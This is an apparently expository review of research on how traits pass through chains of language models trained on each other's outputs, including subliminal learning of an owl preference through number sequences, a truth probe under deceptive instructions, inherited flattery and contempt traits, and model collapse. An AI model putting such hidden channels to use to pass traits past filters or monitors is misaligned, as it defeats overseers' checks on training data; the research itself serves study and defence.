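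Tiwari and colleagues analyzed one probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of 16,384 learned directions. They ranked these directions by how strongly the probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 directions ranked in the top 100 on both lists. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, removing shared directions changed 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

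The gap was narrower when they chose the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% for shared directions and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Nearly all the changes were from "true" to "false", and they did not make the model more accurate.

Steering experiments need the same care. Li and Subramani added a vector to a word's state to turn, say, a past tense into an "-ing" form. This worked well in most models, but they measured success by whether their own probe changed its prediction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) checked the models' word predictions instead. In four models, probes identified a concept's category with roughly 50% to 90% accuracy, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

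## A trait passed through ten generations of distillation

A trained network usually adds no noise between its layers, but noise enters at every step when each model in a series is trained on the previous model's outputs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one trait through ten such steps. They gave a language model a preference for owls, then trained each later model only on number sequences generated by the model before it. The last models still mentioned owls in about a fifth of their answers to questions about animals.

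### Where the noise enters

A lineage has other sources of noise besides random decoding and finite samples. A filter may discard some of the teacher's outputs, and training adds its own randomness, for example through the order of the examples. In similar experiments, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used for training.

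A large dataset, like a very wide noisy layer, can make up for how little information each example carries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the teacher has the trait, and the trait makes it end a sequence in an odd digit 51% of the time instead of 50%. One sequence carries only 0.00007 bits about the toss, but someone with 20,000 sequences can guess the toss with an error rate of 8%. With 444 sequences, the error rate is 42%.

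In Vo and colleagues' experiment, every student starts as a fresh copy of the same base model. The base carries no information about the lineage's original trait, because it is the same whatever that trait was. But it acts like a shared key, since its weights determine how a fondness for owls shifts the digits, and a student that starts with the same weights tends to connect that shift with owls.

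Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether these connections have any meaning. For example, a model that loved cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added Gaussian noise to a base model's weights and used the same altered copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the connections were meaningful. Teacher and student share the same random values, so this noise does not act as noise in the chain.

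### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transfer in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved owls, then had it continue number sequences. They filtered out 23% to 38% of the results and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and the student came to prefer owls. Program code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits. Shuffling the numbers eliminated the effect, and transfer between different base models mostly failed.

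They also proved that a student with the same starting point can't move away from its teacher, at least for one small step. A version for squared error takes a few lines. Let the teacher's weights differ from the base's by a small Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size ε towards those outputs changes the student's weights by εJᵀJΔ, and

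Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. If Δ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step cannot reduce the student's preference for them. The argument fails for a student with a different base, because its J is different. The proof doesn't establish how far the student moves, and real training takes many steps on randomly drawn outputs.

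*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's residual stream in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns a similar one. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. The vector's effect on the base model also predicted which traits would transfer. For four of sixteen animals, adding the vector never made the base model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences. On this account, a trait is more likely to transfer if the base model already represents it strongly enough for one direction to produce it.

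### The dispute over low-rank training

Most experiments with public models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls. Transfer weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

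Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three models, but they interpret this differently. Under full training the student still learned the teacher's vector, though more weakly and less consistently, so they think the process is general and that low rank makes it visible.

Calling the effect an "artifact" seems too strong in general, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small image network without LoRA. But neither group's results give any reason to expect a lineage of fully fine-tuned language models to pass on a preference for owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight tasks it tested, so the effect seems less likely to be a quirk of number sequences. Its students also used LoRA, however, so it does not settle the dispute.

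The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues could not produce it in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the target animal almost every time. It also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students to prefer wolves under the prompt "You are ChatGPT". Those students named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

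### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained each teacher on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named owls. The teacher then generated 30,000 continuations of short lists of random numbers. A filter kept only the continuations containing nothing but digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on all of those that passed, using a rank-16 adapter. That student then generated the numbers used to train the next student, and the process repeated through generation ten.

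They ran three lineages this way. They fixed the random seed of one in advance and chose the other two because their teachers produced a high proportion of usable sequences. The results therefore describe three favourable cases and do not estimate what a typical teacher would achieve.

At each generation, they asked the model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. A human rater agreed with the keyword count on all 340 answers checked. They also used a probe that measures how far a model's residual stream has moved from the base model's in the direction of the owl teachers. To keep the test independent, they built each lineage's direction from the other two lineages' teachers.

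| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Probe at layer 24, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.75 |
| 5 | about 30% | about 0.62 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.58 |

The untrained base mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The probe's decline was 0.032 per generation over generations one to five and 0.009 per generation over the next five, so it had slowed but not stopped.

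Two other lineages served as controls. One began with an ordinary copy of the base, and its probe readings were still close to zero after two generations. In the other, the owl teacher answered the number task mostly in words, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter, and the trait almost disappeared at the first step. To test whether the small dataset could explain this, Vo and colleagues trained students on 444 sequences from a successful lineage. On a separate set of questions, these students had an owl rate of 3.9%, down from 36.7% with the full dataset and close to the base's 2.5%.

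The filter makes the noise depend on the teacher. All eight teachers that Vo and colleagues trained with the main recipe mentioned owls in every answer, but the usable share of their number sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A trait can also be too strong to spread. A teacher with a rank-64 adapter mentioned owls in 83% of its answers to the number task, so the filter removed most of them, and its student mentioned owls only 1.7% of the time. Even with equal amounts of data, this teacher's surviving sequences transmitted less of the trait than an ordinary teacher's.

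### Without the system prompt

All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it for testing, the three generation-ten models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The original teachers still did so 75% to 87% of the time, so the questions could reveal the trait without the prompt. Although the generation-ten models' answers no longer showed the trait, it was still decodable. The probe stayed positive on every question, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' values.

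A positive reading alone is weak evidence of a fondness for owls, because with the default prompt, the lineage that had only 444 examples also gave positive readings, 15% to 18% as large as its teacher's. Vo and colleagues tested whether the students' internal changes could produce the behaviour. They measured each final model's average internal shift from the base with the default prompt, then added a vector in that direction to the untrained base at layer 26. At the strongest dose in their main results, the base mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without it. Vectors from the two control lineages produced no mentions.

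The direction that the students learned can thus cause talk of owls even without the prompt. This doesn't show that the students keep the whole trait without the prompt, because the dose was about seven times the shift they show along the teachers' direction in that condition, after adjusting for the difference between layers. Without the prompt, most of what a student has learned may be inactive, and the rest may be too weak to change its answers.

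### Why a 10% loss is not a contraction coefficient

Between generations one and ten, the owl rate shrank by an average factor of

(0.211/0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

per generation. This looks like a chain with η = 0.9, but the factor compares keyword rates for one trait, while η concerns mutual information and covers every source.

Even for owls, the trait can become much weaker while information about its origin hardly falls. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lineage starts with an owl teacher or with the ordinary base model, and that the second kind of lineage never mentions owls. A single answer then carries 1 bit about the toss at generation zero, 0.36 bits at generation one and 0.11 bits at generation ten. But the final models mentioned owls 12, 11 and 15 times in sixty answers each, so anyone who asks them enough questions can recover nearly the whole bit. By the data processing inequality,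 every dataset of plain numbers along the way in these favourable lineages must also have carried nearly the whole bit.

Other features could pass through the same step almost intact. If a teacher ended every sequence with a 7, the filter would not remove those sequences, and the student would almost certainly learn to end its own the same way. The η of the step is therefore probably very close to 1, even if the fondness for owls fades quickly.

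The first step needs separate treatment because generation zero learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. Any part of the trait that numbers cannot carry disappears at that step, and what reaches generation one has already passed through numbers once. A channel with several singular values behaves similarly, since a mixed feature loses its weakest components first. Suppose 33% of the probe's signal shrinks to 26% of its size at each step and the other 67% shrinks to 98.5%. The total is then 0.75, 0.62 and 0.58 after one, five and ten steps, the same as in the table. This is only an illustration, because it fits three points with three adjustable numbers, but it shows that a steep first drop doesn't require a noisier first step. The probe's first drop is also partly built in, because the probe's direction comes from teachers.

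### What a levelling-off would mean

Vo and colleagues fitted a power law to the probe's values from the first seven generations, with the value at generation k proportional to k^(−0.11). The fit predicted the next three values to within 0.002. Extended to generation 100, it gives 0.45, whereas the two-part example above gives 0.15. The owl rate fits a curve that levels off at 23% somewhat better than a steady decline to zero, but that floor is higher than the 21.1% observed at generation ten. Ten generations are too few to determine how the trait behaves in the long run.

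A permanent floor would require the chain to conserve some quantity, either exactly or with errors that shrink fast enough, as in the Telephone Theorem. Sampling noise doesn't shrink from one generation to the next when the datasets are of similar size. A very long plateau is still possible if students correct small errors, as relays with thresholds do.

A floor does not always preserve information about the start of the lineage. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen names wolves in 8.9% of answers without special training. A wolf lineage that declined to 8.9% and stayed there would retain no information about its ancestor. A lasting owl rate of 20% would retain some, if lineages without an owl teacher stayed near zero. Vo and colleagues followed such a lineage for only two generations.

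### Seven traits in ordinary text

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar chains without hiding the trait. They started models with one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. In their simplest setting, each model answered requests for advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers.

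Most traits held steady or faded, and more data helped them last. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough data it persisted for at least 20 generations in one set of runs. These results suggest that a trait lasts if it appears often enough in each dataset, but a language model assigned the scores, and they are not directly comparable with the owl rates.

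Traits rarely grew stronger. In a variant where the models wrote free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 runs. In the advice setting, optimism grew in one run that started from 24 examples but faded with 26. Growth usually made the writing less coherent, and one model eventually produced little but lucky emojis.

The exception was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Roe and colleagues started each model from its predecessor's weights and trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the initial model's. Traits then grew over many generations, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the initial model each generation removed nearly all of this growth.

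A trait can grow stronger over generations without violating the data processing inequality. If every lineage became as optimistic as possible, regardless of how it started, the final level of optimism would carry no information about the first model.

### Rare words disappear first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a broader kind of loss that they call model collapse, in which rare events vanish first and the whole distribution later narrows. They attribute it to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

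Finite samples are enough on their own. Suppose each model reproduces the word frequencies in its data exactly and then writes a new dataset of the same size. A word that occurred once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset, and once it is absent it can never return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least

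1 − exp(−λ/k).

Their more precise formula for rare words gives a word that occurred once about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with 82% for one that occurred ten times and almost exactly 100% for one that occurred a hundred times. Under model collapse, therefore, common features should last, whether or not they are important.

If the chain never ends and the datasets stay the same size, only one word remains. That word still carries some information about the original distribution, because its chance of being the last survivor equals its original frequency. Suppose one of two words originally had a frequency of 90%, and either was equally likely to be the frequent one. The survivor would be the frequent word 90% of the time, so it would carry 0.53 bits about which word that was. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this outcome total collapse and describes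 it as a complete loss of information about the original distribution, which is not quite right in terms of mutual information. The process is also slow. With datasets of n words, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round, so with 20,000 words it takes about 14,000 rounds to halve.

Real models add other errors. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text, and its predictions of the original text got worse. Later models also produced passages that the first model would hardly ever have written. The decline was minor when 10% of the original data went into every generation, since that data did not have to pass through the intermediate models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier results in which errors grow without limit when the sample size stays fixed. *Markovian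 Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that the severity of model collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

### Drift towards what learners already expect

Psychologists had studied similar chains to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that every learner begins with the same prior, a probability P(h) for each possible language h. The learner hears data d, uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(h|d), picks a language at random according to those probabilities, and produces data for the next learner.

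If one learner's language has the distribution P(h), so does the next learner's, because

Σ_d Σ_h P(h) P(d|h) P(h′|d) = Σ_d P(d) P(h′|d) = P(h′).

The chain converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually move from any language to any other and the chain does not cycle. The second-largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix determines how fast it converges.

Suppose that learners give a trait a prior probability of 10%, and that a student whose teacher has the trait fails to acquire it 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then implies that a student whose teacher lacks it acquires it 1.1% of the time. The eigenvalue is 1 − 0.1 − 0.011 = 0.889. If the first model has the trait, the tenth generation has it with probability 38%, compared with 7% if the first model lacks it. By generation fifty, both probabilities are about 10%. More data per generation would slow the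 convergence but not change the limit. On this account, the features that last are those with high prior probability among the learners, and they eventually carry no information about the first teacher.

Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome depends on the data as well as the prior if learners always choose the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. With clear enough data, every student could recover its teacher's language, and the language would pass down the chain unchanged.

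Starting every generation from a fresh copy of the same base acts much like a shared prior, although fine-tuning is not Bayesian inference. This fits the decline of the owl rate towards the base's near-zero rate, and Roe and colleagues' finding that larger datasets help traits persist. It also fits the exception in their experiments, where each model continues from its predecessor's weights. The starting point then moves along with the trait, so nothing pulls the lineage back to the original base.
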